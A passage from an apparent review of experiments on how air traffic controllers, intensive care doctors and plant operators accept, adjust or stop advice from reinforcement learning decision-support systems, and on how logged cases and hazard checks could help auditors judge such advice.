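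These trainees accepted their own solutions in 14 of 18 decisions (77.8%) and their colleagues' in 12 of 18 (66.7%). The difference was not significant, as *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) also reports. With so few decisions, even a difference as large as MUFASA's would usually not have been significant, so the result is compatible with either a real preference for one's own solutions or no preference.

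The fuller display also seemed to encourage trainees to change aircraft speeds instead of only turning them. All the "own" solutions came from sessions with the simpler display, so they may have been less representative of what the trainees would do with the fuller one. Westin concludes that a solution that matches an operator's preferences on one interface may not match them on another. A log therefore needs to record which version of the screen operators used, as well as which valve was installed.

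### How consistent controllers are

Inconsistency has the most supporting evidence. Westin analysed controllers' manual solutions from both projects and counted a controller as consistent if at least three of their four solutions to the same conflict followed the same pattern. The table shows the results for the 16 Irish controllers, based on 64 solutions to each conflict except the second, which has 63 because one was lost.

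| Conflict | Different solutions | Consistent in whether they instructed one aircraft or both | Consistent in which aircraft passed ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| 2 | 32 | 10 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| 3 | 27 | 10 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 4 | 19 | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

In three of the four conflicts, most controllers consistently sent the same aircraft ahead but varied the instructions they used to do so. In the second conflict, only one controller repeatedly chose the same aircraft, the same type of instruction and the same direction.

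Inconsistency could therefore have caused the rejections, as Westin and colleagues say, since a controller might not choose the replayed solution the next time. The researchers may also have replayed the wrong aspect of the controllers' behaviour. In the follow-up, they based "own" advice on choices such as which aircraft to turn, but they later found that other patterns described many of the controllers better.

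Engineers who tie an agent to a log face the same choice. Suppose plant operators always bring the temperature back within an hour, but sometimes open the valve to 60% for twenty minutes and sometimes to 50% for forty. These count as different actions if the method compares valve openings, but as the same action if it compares the resulting temperatures. The choice also affects the audit, because an auditor may find no precedents when searching for right turns of exactly 15 degrees, but dozens when searching for cases in which the same aircraft passed ahead. The record should state which definition the system used.

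Asking operators what they usually do would not solve this problem. Seven of the 14 Swedish participants consistently sent one particular aircraft behind the other. When the researchers later showed them the same conflict in a questionnaire, nobody proposed that solution, and four proposed the opposite.

### MAHALO: personal, group and optimised advice

Replays work only for conflicts that a controller has already solved, so the MAHALO project (2022) tried to build advisers that could learn. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report on 34 controllers. They excluded two because of faulty data, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers received three kinds of advice:

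- *Personal* advice followed the controller's own habits.
- *Group* advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers. The Italian version used 720 solutions, and the Swedish version used 1,296 from both countries.
- *Optimised* advice came from a reinforcement learning agent that adjusted the settings of a conventional conflict-avoidance algorithm. Its aims were to keep aircraft apart and minimize detours, and it used no data from controllers.

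The only reinforcement learning agent in the experiment was therefore also the only adviser not tied to controllers' actions. MAHALO compared ways of giving advice but did not test an agent trained by offline reinforcement learning on controllers' logs.

The researchers had planned to train a separate network for each controller to sort solutions into 16 categories by the size and direction of the turn. With 36 solutions, each network had only about two examples per category, and the training was unstable. They instead looked for patterns in each controller's six attempts at the same conflict and built the personal advice by hand. These hand-built models were also unreliable because, although a few controllers solved the conflict the same way each time, most varied their choice of aircraft, the direction of the turn or the separation.

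Personal models can work under easier conditions. Westin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with twelve novices, in which networks trained on one person performed significantly better than networks trained on everyone's combined data. The personal networks were more accurate for people whose solutions were more consistent. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) recommend that developers of future systems collect a lot of data from each controller over a longer period and consider supplementing it with synthetic data. Synthetic cases might help a model learn, but an auditor could not use them as precedents because nobody took those actions.

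### Why the results reversed

The controllers in Italy and Sweden responded very differently to the three kinds of advice. The aircraft crossed at 68 degrees in conflict A and at 134 degrees in conflict B.

| Country and conflict | Agreement ratings | Separation targeted by the optimised advice |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised higher than personal and group | 6.6 nautical miles |
| Italy, B | No overall difference | 7.7 |
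| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised higher than group | 10.7 |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group higher than optimised | 10.5 |

The last column shows a possible reason. The researchers gave the reinforcement learning agent different options in the two countries, so the "optimised" advice was quite different in each. In Italy the agent recommended a small turn early, which left the aircraft closer together than most of the personal advice did. In Sweden it gave its advice 96 to 114 seconds into the scenario and kept the aircraft much farther apart.

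The controllers' corrections show the same reversal. For conflict A, the Italian controllers changed the separation in the optimised advice by an average of 0.54 nautical miles and in the personal advice by 1.62. In Sweden, the averages were 2.02 for the optimised advice and 0.70 for the personal advice. The Swedish controllers often adjusted the optimised advice for this conflict even though they rated their agreement with it highly.

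For conflict A in Italy, controllers also rated the optimised advice as closer to what they would have done than the personal advice, even though the personal advice came from models built from their own solutions and the agent had never seen a controller's decision. Operators can therefore find a recommendation familiar when the system has no precedent for it, so an auditor has to search the log for a precedent rather than infer one from the operators' reactions.

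Westin and colleagues conclude that personalization makes advice more acceptable, but their Swedish results support this better than their Italian ones. The results from both countries fit the narrower conclusion that controllers respond better to advice whose target separation is close to the one they prefer, whatever method produced the advice.

### Why explanations did not raise acceptance

MAHALO also varied how much the display revealed about the advice. The simplest version showed only a line for the recommended heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the third added text stating the system's target separation. The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice when they had more information, but found no main effect. If anything, controllers responded slightly worse with more information.

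The likely reason is that the additional information helped controllers notice when they disagreed with the advice. Suppose an adviser aims for 10 nautical miles, and two controllers each accept 70% of its advice when they see only the line. If the display also shows the target, a controller who prefers 10 miles might accept 90%, while one who prefers 6 might accept 50%. The average would still be 70%, even though the explanation helped both controllers decide according to their preferences.

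To look for this pattern, Westin and colleagues divided the controllers in each country into those whose usual separation was closer to the optimised advice and those farther from it. With more information, the first group's responses generally stayed the same or improved, while the second group's got worse. The evidence is fairly weak because each group had only seven or nine people. Comparing the groups on all seven measures, for two conflicts in two countries and at three levels of information, takes 84 tests, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and ten of those favoured the first group.

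Average acceptance did not change, but this does not mean that the explanations failed, because a good explanation should lower acceptance of advice that does not suit the situation. The experiment did not show that they worked either. The explanation text gave the system's target separation but no reason for it. To measure understanding, the researchers asked controllers whether they could understand why the system had suggested a solution, but did not ask them to predict its advice in a new situation.

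Cocchioni and colleagues conclude from the project that a system does not need to be transparent as long as it does the right thing. That may be true of whether controllers will accept its advice, but an auditor needs the system's reasons and records to find out whether it did the right thing.

A newer paper, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025; manuscript online July 2026), applies explanation methods directly to a reinforcement learning agent for air traffic control. The researchers trained the agent to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone by turning five degrees left, turning five degrees right or keeping its heading at each step. A saliency chart showed how sensitive the highest Q-value was to each of six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target,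 and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. In the flight they analysed, the zone's coordinates had the most influence while the aircraft was passing close to the zone, and the target mattered most on the final approach.

No controllers took part, so the paper does not show whether the chart would help them. An auditor would also have reason to doubt the chart, because the zone is always in the same place in the simulation that Mehmeti and colleagues describe. The agent was never trained with the zone elsewhere, so the data do not determine how its Q-values should respond to the zone's coordinates. A high score for these inputs could come from arbitrary features of the network. The chart also covers only the highest Q-value, not the choice between turns.

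### Personal and pooled logs

Most agents that learn from a log learn from many operators at once. In the experiments, controllers responded differently to advice based on other people's decisions. MUFASA's controllers accepted a colleague's solution less often than their own. In MAHALO, controllers agreed least with the group advice for one Swedish conflict, but for the other it did about as well as the personal advice. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that shaping advice to the group's preferences adds no benefit for acceptance or agreement.

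Advice pooled from a group of controllers can be unpopular if it averages their preferences. The MAHALO controllers tended to form two clusters by preferred separation. If half of a group aims for 6 nautical miles and the other half for 10, a model that learns the average recommends 8, which suits neither half. A method that only chooses among logged actions would not recommend 8, but it would still give some controllers the solution that the others prefer.

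For an audit, a pooled log is usually better. Suppose ten operators each contributed 20 of the 200 cases in the valve example. An agent tied to one operator's log would have only those 20 cases, spread over several valve settings, so SPIBB would copy the operator. Of the ten cases in which the valve was opened to 80%, this operator might have handled only one, too few for an auditor to judge how well that setting works.

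Pooling several operators' actions also provides a check on individual habits. If one operator always cools too strongly, an agent that has learned only from that operator may recommend the same mistake. The operator then sees the advice as confirmation, although it has no independent support. Colleagues who handled the same situation differently can provide evidence of a better action, as long as the log identifies who made each decision. Without names or codes, an auditor cannot tell whether ten matching actions came from ten operators or from one.

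Tailoring advice to each controller also creates practical problems. Westin points out that controllers work in pairs and hand over to each other often, so they need to understand what their colleague is doing. If the advice changes with the person on duty, a controller could take over halfway through a solution that the system would not have recommended to them. To reproduce a recommendation, an auditor would also need to know whose model was active.

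Westin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the adviser optimizes its solutions but lets controllers adjust certain settings. They suggest target separation as the most promising candidate. Engineers could combine this with a pooled log, so that cases from all operators support the choice of action and one recorded number reflects the individual operator's preference. The auditor could then rerun the system with a standard setting to see how much the preference changed the recommendation. The controller experiments did not test this combination.

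### Starting with familiar advice

Westin and colleagues propose that a new system should at first give advice that closely matches the operator's own style. As trust and use increase, the system would gradually move from that style towards better solutions, acting as a kind of trainer. They argue that operators may not trust a system until they have used it, but may not use it until they trust it. Familiar advice could help them start using it.

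The MUFASA results give some support to the first step, because controllers accepted their own solutions more often, but none of these experiments tests the second. The controllers worked with the advisers for a few hours at most, and no adviser changed its style as the controllers got used to it. Westin calls for long-term studies.

A more basic problem is that the early advice is weak evidence of the quality of the later advice. An operator who accepts fifty copies of their own decisions has learned that the system can copy them, but has no evidence that it can improve on them. They may still trust it when its advice starts to differ from what they would have done. Westin acknowledges that conformance can increase trust regardless of how good the advice is, and that it can conceal poor performance. This could be dangerous because operators might keep accepting the advice after it has changed,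 just as the two experienced controllers accepted advice they disagreed with.

The proposal would be safer if operators knew about each change and could reverse it, as with the adjustable setting described earlier. If the system loosens the tie on its own, the operator may not know whether an unusual recommendation reflects a new situation or a new setting. Cocchioni and colleagues are more cautious than the 2015 proposal. They argue that imitating the operator should not be the main aim, and that a system that goes against an operator's preferences should be able to explain why its solution is better.

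A plant that adopted the gradual approach would need to evaluate each stage separately. The evidence for approving an 80% opening in the sixth month would have to come from logged outcomes, simulation or supervised trials, not from high acceptance in the first month, when the agent recommended the operator's usual 60%. Each recommendation's record would also need to show how closely the system was following the operator at the time.

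## Experiments in intensive care and plant control rooms

The controllers in MUFASA saw only safe advice, so the experiment could not test whether they would notice dangerous advice. Researchers have since given intensive care doctors both safe and unsafe advice in a simulated ward. Much of the work with doctors builds on one reinforcement learning agent, the AI Clinician, which its developers restricted to treatments that doctors had often used.

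### How the AI Clinician learned

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports that it learned from the intensive care records of 17,083 patients in Boston. Its developers divided each record into four-hour blocks and grouped blocks with similar patient readings into 750 states. In each state the agent chooses among 25 treatments, which combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. Its reward depends on whether the patient survived for 90 days.

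*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), written by the agent's developers, explains that they allowed only decisions that doctors had made relatively often. It also stresses that the agent was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for use as a medical device. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the agent with newer data and estimated a treatment's value in a given state only if doctors had used it there more than five times.

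Requiring at least six cases ensures that an auditor can find some precedents, but even if all six patients survived, the true death rate could be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence).

### Other doctors' doses and the agent's dose

Nagendran and colleagues tested how different kinds of advice affect prescriptions. They showed 86 intensive care doctors a series of patient records on a computer and asked them to choose a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients, some under each of four conditions:

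- *No advice.* The doctor saw only the patient's data.
- *Other doctors' doses.* A chart showed the spread of doses that doctors in the log had given to patients in the same state.
- *AI dose.* The screen displayed the AI Clinician's recommendation.
- *AI dose with explanation.* The screen also listed the five most important readings.

The table shows how far the average dose moved from the dose that doctors chose without advice. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect.

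| Advice | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | p-value | Shift in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The 70 ml shift had a p-value of 0.87 although the 85 ml shift was significant, probably because shifts count as positive in either direction. Different doctors treated the same patient under different conditions, so their doses would have differed somewhat even if everyone had ignored the advice.

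Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced doctors more than their peers did. But their tests compare each kind of advice with no advice, so they do not show that one kind had more influence than the other. The peers' logged doses may also have moved doctors less because they were closer to what the doctors would have prescribed anyway. Suppose doctors prescribe 100 ml per hour without advice, doctors in the log gave 110, and the agent recommends 250. A doctor who fully adopts the logged dose raises the prescription by 10 ml per hour, while one who goes only 40% of the way to the agent's dose raises it by 60.

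The experiment provides little evidence about the value of citing past practice. The chart showed which doses were common but not individual patients or their outcomes, so a doctor could not check whether a common dose had worked or whether the patients who received it resembled the one on the screen. The chart also appeared without the AI dose, so nobody used past practice to judge a recommendation.

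The explanation did not add to the influence of the AI dose. It ranked the readings closest to the average for the patient's state, so it described why the agent had put the patient in that state, not why it recommended that dose. The explanation would have been identical if the agent had recommended twice as much fluid in the same state. Several doctors also said that the listed readings did not seem physiologically plausible.

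Trainees rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and senior doctors rated it at 2.0. Neither these ratings nor a doctor's general attitude to AI predicted how closely the doctor followed the explained advice. A hospital therefore has to measure prescriptions to find out how an explanation affects them.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians in the United States to think aloud while treating four patients. The researchers chose cases in which the agent recommended a different treatment from the one clinicians in the log had most often given. Each clinician treated one patient without AI advice, one with a written recommendation, and one with a written recommendation and a chart of the readings that determined the patient's state. For the remaining patient, a different chart compared five treatments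 by estimated value, with colours showing how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients.

Clinicians chose the agent's treatment about 42% of the time when they could see its recommendation, compared with 33% when they could not. The charts made no clear difference to this rate. Clinicians did rate the AI as more useful with the chart of readings than with words alone, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that increase could be due to practice, because everyone saw the conditions in the same order.

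The chart of five treatments gave clinicians a limited view of precedents, and they disagreed about how useful this was. Four found it reassuring to see what others had done. Three worried that it would steer inexperienced clinicians towards common errors, and one of them said, "I'm highly suspect of what other people do." Another clinician had planned to restart vasopressors but switched to fluids, partly because few others had used vasopressors in that situation. There is no way to tell whether the switch was an improvement. The chart did not show outcomes for the patients behind each colour, and it combined past practice with the agent's values, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two.

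Half of the clinicians *negotiated* with the agent, meaning they accepted some parts of its advice and rejected or postponed others. One planned to give fluids first and add the recommended vasopressor a couple of hours later if blood pressure did not respond. Another agreed with the recommendation to give fluids and was glad to let the agent set the amount. Of the other twelve, seven ignored the advice, three either followed it completely or not at all, and two always accepted at least part of it.

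An accept-or-reject button would misrepresent most of these negotiated decisions. An auditor needs to know which part of the advice the clinician changed, the dose of each drug, and when the patient received it. Once the clinician changes the advice, the agent's value for the full recommendation no longer applies. If the agent recommended fluids and a vasopressor together but the clinician gave only fluids, the auditor should look up the agent's value for fluids alone, provided the log contained enough cases to estimate it.

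The advice may also have moved clinicians away from usual practice without leading them to adopt the agent's recommendation. They agreed with the majority of senior doctors in 63% of decisions without advice and 50% with it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians who saw the advice departed from the senior doctors' choice in 36 decisions, and only six of these fully matched the agent's recommendation.

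Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient before deciding, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The agent did not have this information, and a case cited from the same log would not contain it either.

Some recommended doses also looked strange to the clinicians, even though the agent chose among common logged actions. The third of its five fluid levels was 75 ml over four hours, and one clinician had never ordered such a small dose. The log recorded the total for each four-hour block, and the developers had sorted these totals into groups with roughly equal numbers of blocks. Most blocks contained little fluid, so the levels were low. A system that cites cases should therefore show the doctor's original order as well as the category engineers later assigned to it.

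### Catching unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would stop dangerous AI recommendations. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise the prescription. Finally, the doctor stated whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

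The AI was fictitious, and the researchers wrote all its recommendations. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, with doses that were far too high or far too low for at least one drug. The first recommendation was always safe, so that the doctors would start with some trust in the system.

| Recommendation | Times shown | Stopped by the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 76 | 83% |
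| Safe | 152 | 29% |

The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure also includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. The 29% for safe recommendations excludes them, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Doctors clearly could tell the two kinds of advice apart, although they still let about 13 unsafe recommendations through and stopped about 44 safe ones. How useful that ability is depends on how common unsafe advice is. If a hospital's agent made 1,000 recommendations, ten of them unsafe, and doctors stopped the same proportions, they would stop about eight unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. Only about 3% of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe. An auditor who reviewed only the stopped recommendations would miss the other two unsafe ones, which would be among the roughly 700 that doctors had let through.

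Real errors are also likely to be harder to spot. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have raised the detection rate. Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but the gap is a reason not to expect 83% for subtler mistakes.

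Unsafe advice increased the share of cases in which doctors wanted a senior or second opinion, from 40% before they saw any advice to 57% afterwards. Junior doctors wanted one much more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%). Asking for help is a safeguard only if a colleague is available, which may not be the case on a night shift in a hospital or control room.

Colleagues can also make a decision worse. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it. A record of the screen and the final button press would not include the nurse's attempts.

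### What the doctors looked at

The screen in the simulated ward displayed four explanations next to every recommendation:

- how much higher its Q-value was than those of the alternatives
- the predicted effect of the new doses on short-term mortality
- the five most important readings
- the three training examples that had most influenced the agent

The training examples are the closest any of these experiments came to testing logged cases alongside unsafe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking glasses to analyse where 19 of the 38 doctors looked. The equipment did not work well enough for the others.

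Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect.

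The doctors did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice either. They had already examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so an extreme dose was probably enough to make them reject the advice. An auditor who reviews the case later has done neither and may depend more on the explanation and the records.

Doctors gave the training examples the most attention for their size, about six times as much as if they had looked around at random. But they rated the examples' usefulness at 1.4 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. The examples took longer to read because they contained more text than the other explanations. Examples that influence an agent's training also don't have to resemble the current patient, which may have made their relevance hard to see.

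Logged cases may still help detect errors despite this low rating. For each patient, the safe and unsafe recommendations came with identical explanations, so the examples were not chosen to support the dose on the screen. In a real system, a search for cases behind an extreme dose might have found none, or found patients who died after receiving it, and either result could have warned the doctor. The experiment also showed all four explanations at once and had no condition without explanations, so it could not measure what any of them contributed.

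An explanation may persuade people even when it is poor. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones. Logged cases might work the same way. An operator who sees three past cases beside a recommendation could find their presence reassuring and not check whether they match the current situation.

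### Checking recommendations against known hazards

An auditor can also look for unsafe recommendations without relying on a doctor's reaction or a precedent. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazardous decisions using medical literature and expert opinion. They counted how often the doctors in the log had made each one and how often the AI Clinician would have recommended it.

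| Hazardous decision | Records where it was possible | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid when blood pressure is very low | 29,089 | 54% |
| Giving the maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is high | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Giving no fluid when blood pressure is very low and the patient probably lacks fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Giving the maximum fluid dose when blood pressure is normal and the patient probably has too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

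Doctors left very low blood pressure almost untreated in 15,630 of the 29,089 records, so a system that cites past cases could cite thousands of precedents for advising the same. A check against a written rule still flags that advice.

But the rule may be wrong for a particular patient. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill overall, and may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment at the end of life, but some probably remained in the data. Doctors may also raise blood pressure deliberately after certain brain haemorrhages. A clinician therefore needs to review any flagged recommendation, and the relevant logged cases could help if they recorded the doctors' reasons.

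The AI Clinician recommended hazardous decisions less often than doctors made them in three of the four situations. The difference was not significant for withholding fluid from patients who probably lacked it. The researchers then subtracted 30 points from the reward for every hazardous decision in the log and retrained the agent.

| Decision-maker | Hazardous decisions in 984,269 records |
|---|---|
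| Doctors | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 |

The retrained agent still recommended 88% as many hazardous decisions as the doctors made, because a penalty does not rule an action out. A shield that blocked these decisions would have reduced the number to zero, but it would also have blocked them for patients with a good reason for unusual treatment. The counts come from the training data, so an auditor would want to repeat the check on patients from other hospitals.

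In the study, the estimated policy values were 99.5 for the original agent, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. Sivaraman and colleagues write that values for this kind of agent can range from −100 to 100, where higher values mean better survival. If the same range applies here, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, which is hard to believe for severe sepsis. The hazard counts are more useful to an auditor because anyone with the data, the policy and the four rules can reproduce them.

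These counts show how often recommendations break a rule that experts consider important, but they do not measure harm. Festor and colleagues did not compare patients' outcomes after hazardous and safe decisions, because such a comparison would face the usual problems of evaluating a policy from data produced by other people's decisions. A chemical plant could apply the same method by listing hazardous combinations, such as a high temperature and a nearly closed cooling valve, then running the agent on every state in its archive.

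### Advice in a plant control room

The doctors in the simulated ward had no time limit and took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient, but a plant operator may have to deal with several alarms at once. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) studied this situation with chemical engineering students in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The paper reports 47 participants in total, but its group sizes, 23 without AI support and 25 with it, add up to 48.

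Everyone could open written procedures on a screen. The group with AI support also had a panel that showed the likely fault and the steps to correct it. An *influence diagram*, a model that links causes, actions and consequences through probabilities, detected the fault and selected the procedure. If the operator had to set a value, such as a valve opening, the diagram recommended a range and a reinforcement learning agent calculated an exact value. The panel displayed the agent's value only if it fell within the range.

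This system limits the agent without using logged operator actions. Engineers built the influence diagram from physical equations and expert knowledge, and the agent learned by interacting with the process. An auditor could check the equations and the range but would have no precedents to look up.

Each participant dealt with three faults, including a failure of the nitrogen supply that keeps a methanol tank at the right pressure. Abbas and colleagues compared the two groups on many measures.

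| Measure | Group with AI support, compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover from the fault | Shorter |
| Accuracy of control actions | Higher |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Situational awareness | Lower |
| Consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or overheating | Nearly the same |

The AI group also scored higher on overall performance, but this score depended on how quickly participants recovered from the fault. The support therefore made them faster but did not clearly make the plant safer. In the most difficult scenario, with many alarms and an overheating reactor, the AI group's accuracy fell and its reported workload rose. Participants found it hard to follow the exact values while handling everything else.

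Situational awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Abbas and colleagues measured it with questions about monitoring, planning and intervention, and with a self-rating questionnaire. The AI group scored lower on both, but the paper's abstract and conclusion describe an increase. The lower scores fit the eye-tracking data, in which participants with AI support concentrated on the suggestion panel and paid less attention to the procedures.

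Lower awareness could be dangerous when the advice is wrong, because operators then need their own understanding of the plant's state to notice the error. The experiment did not test this, since it was designed on the assumption that the agent's values were the best available. It also did not test experienced operators. Among participants with AI support, those more familiar with the industry tended to prefer the written procedures to the panel.

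One participant followed the procedures instead of the AI's advice, failed to control the fault, and still gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had relied on it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that this person thought the advice would have led to a better outcome.

The simulator's records were more informative about reliance than this trust score. They included every alarm, the number of procedures and plant screens each participant opened, and each press of the button that acknowledged a suggestion. An auditor could use such records to see whether an operator had consulted anything else before acting. Abbas and colleagues used them to train a statistical model that identified participants who were about to fail in the most difficult scenario, with a reported accuracy of 95.8%. They compared the model's predictions with the participants' known results to work out which ones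 meant failure, so the model still needs testing on new operators.

### A direct test of logged cases

The doctors and students in these experiments acted as operators. None of the experiments had auditors judge the same recommendations with and without logged cases.

Nagendran and colleagues propose combining safe and unsafe advice with good, poor or no explanations, which gives six conditions. An audit experiment could adapt this design by using logged cases as the explanations. Some auditors would see the most relevant cases with their outcomes, some would see cases that looked similar but differed in an important way, and some would see none. All would receive the same basic records, so that any difference between the groups could be attributed to the cases.

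The planted errors would need to be of different kinds. Cases with outcomes might help an auditor notice that an 80% valve opening had often led to overcooling. They would probably not reveal a stuck flow meter, and they could make a mistake in the plant's written procedure look well supported. The researchers should report the detection rate for each kind of error, how many sound recommendations the auditors wrongly rejected, and how long the auditors took.

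Such an experiment would need about 150 independent judgements of faulty recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% in the share of errors found, at the usual 5% significance level. The simulated ward produced 76 in total. Judgements by the same auditor are not fully independent, so researchers would need more if each auditor reviewed more than one faulty recommendation.
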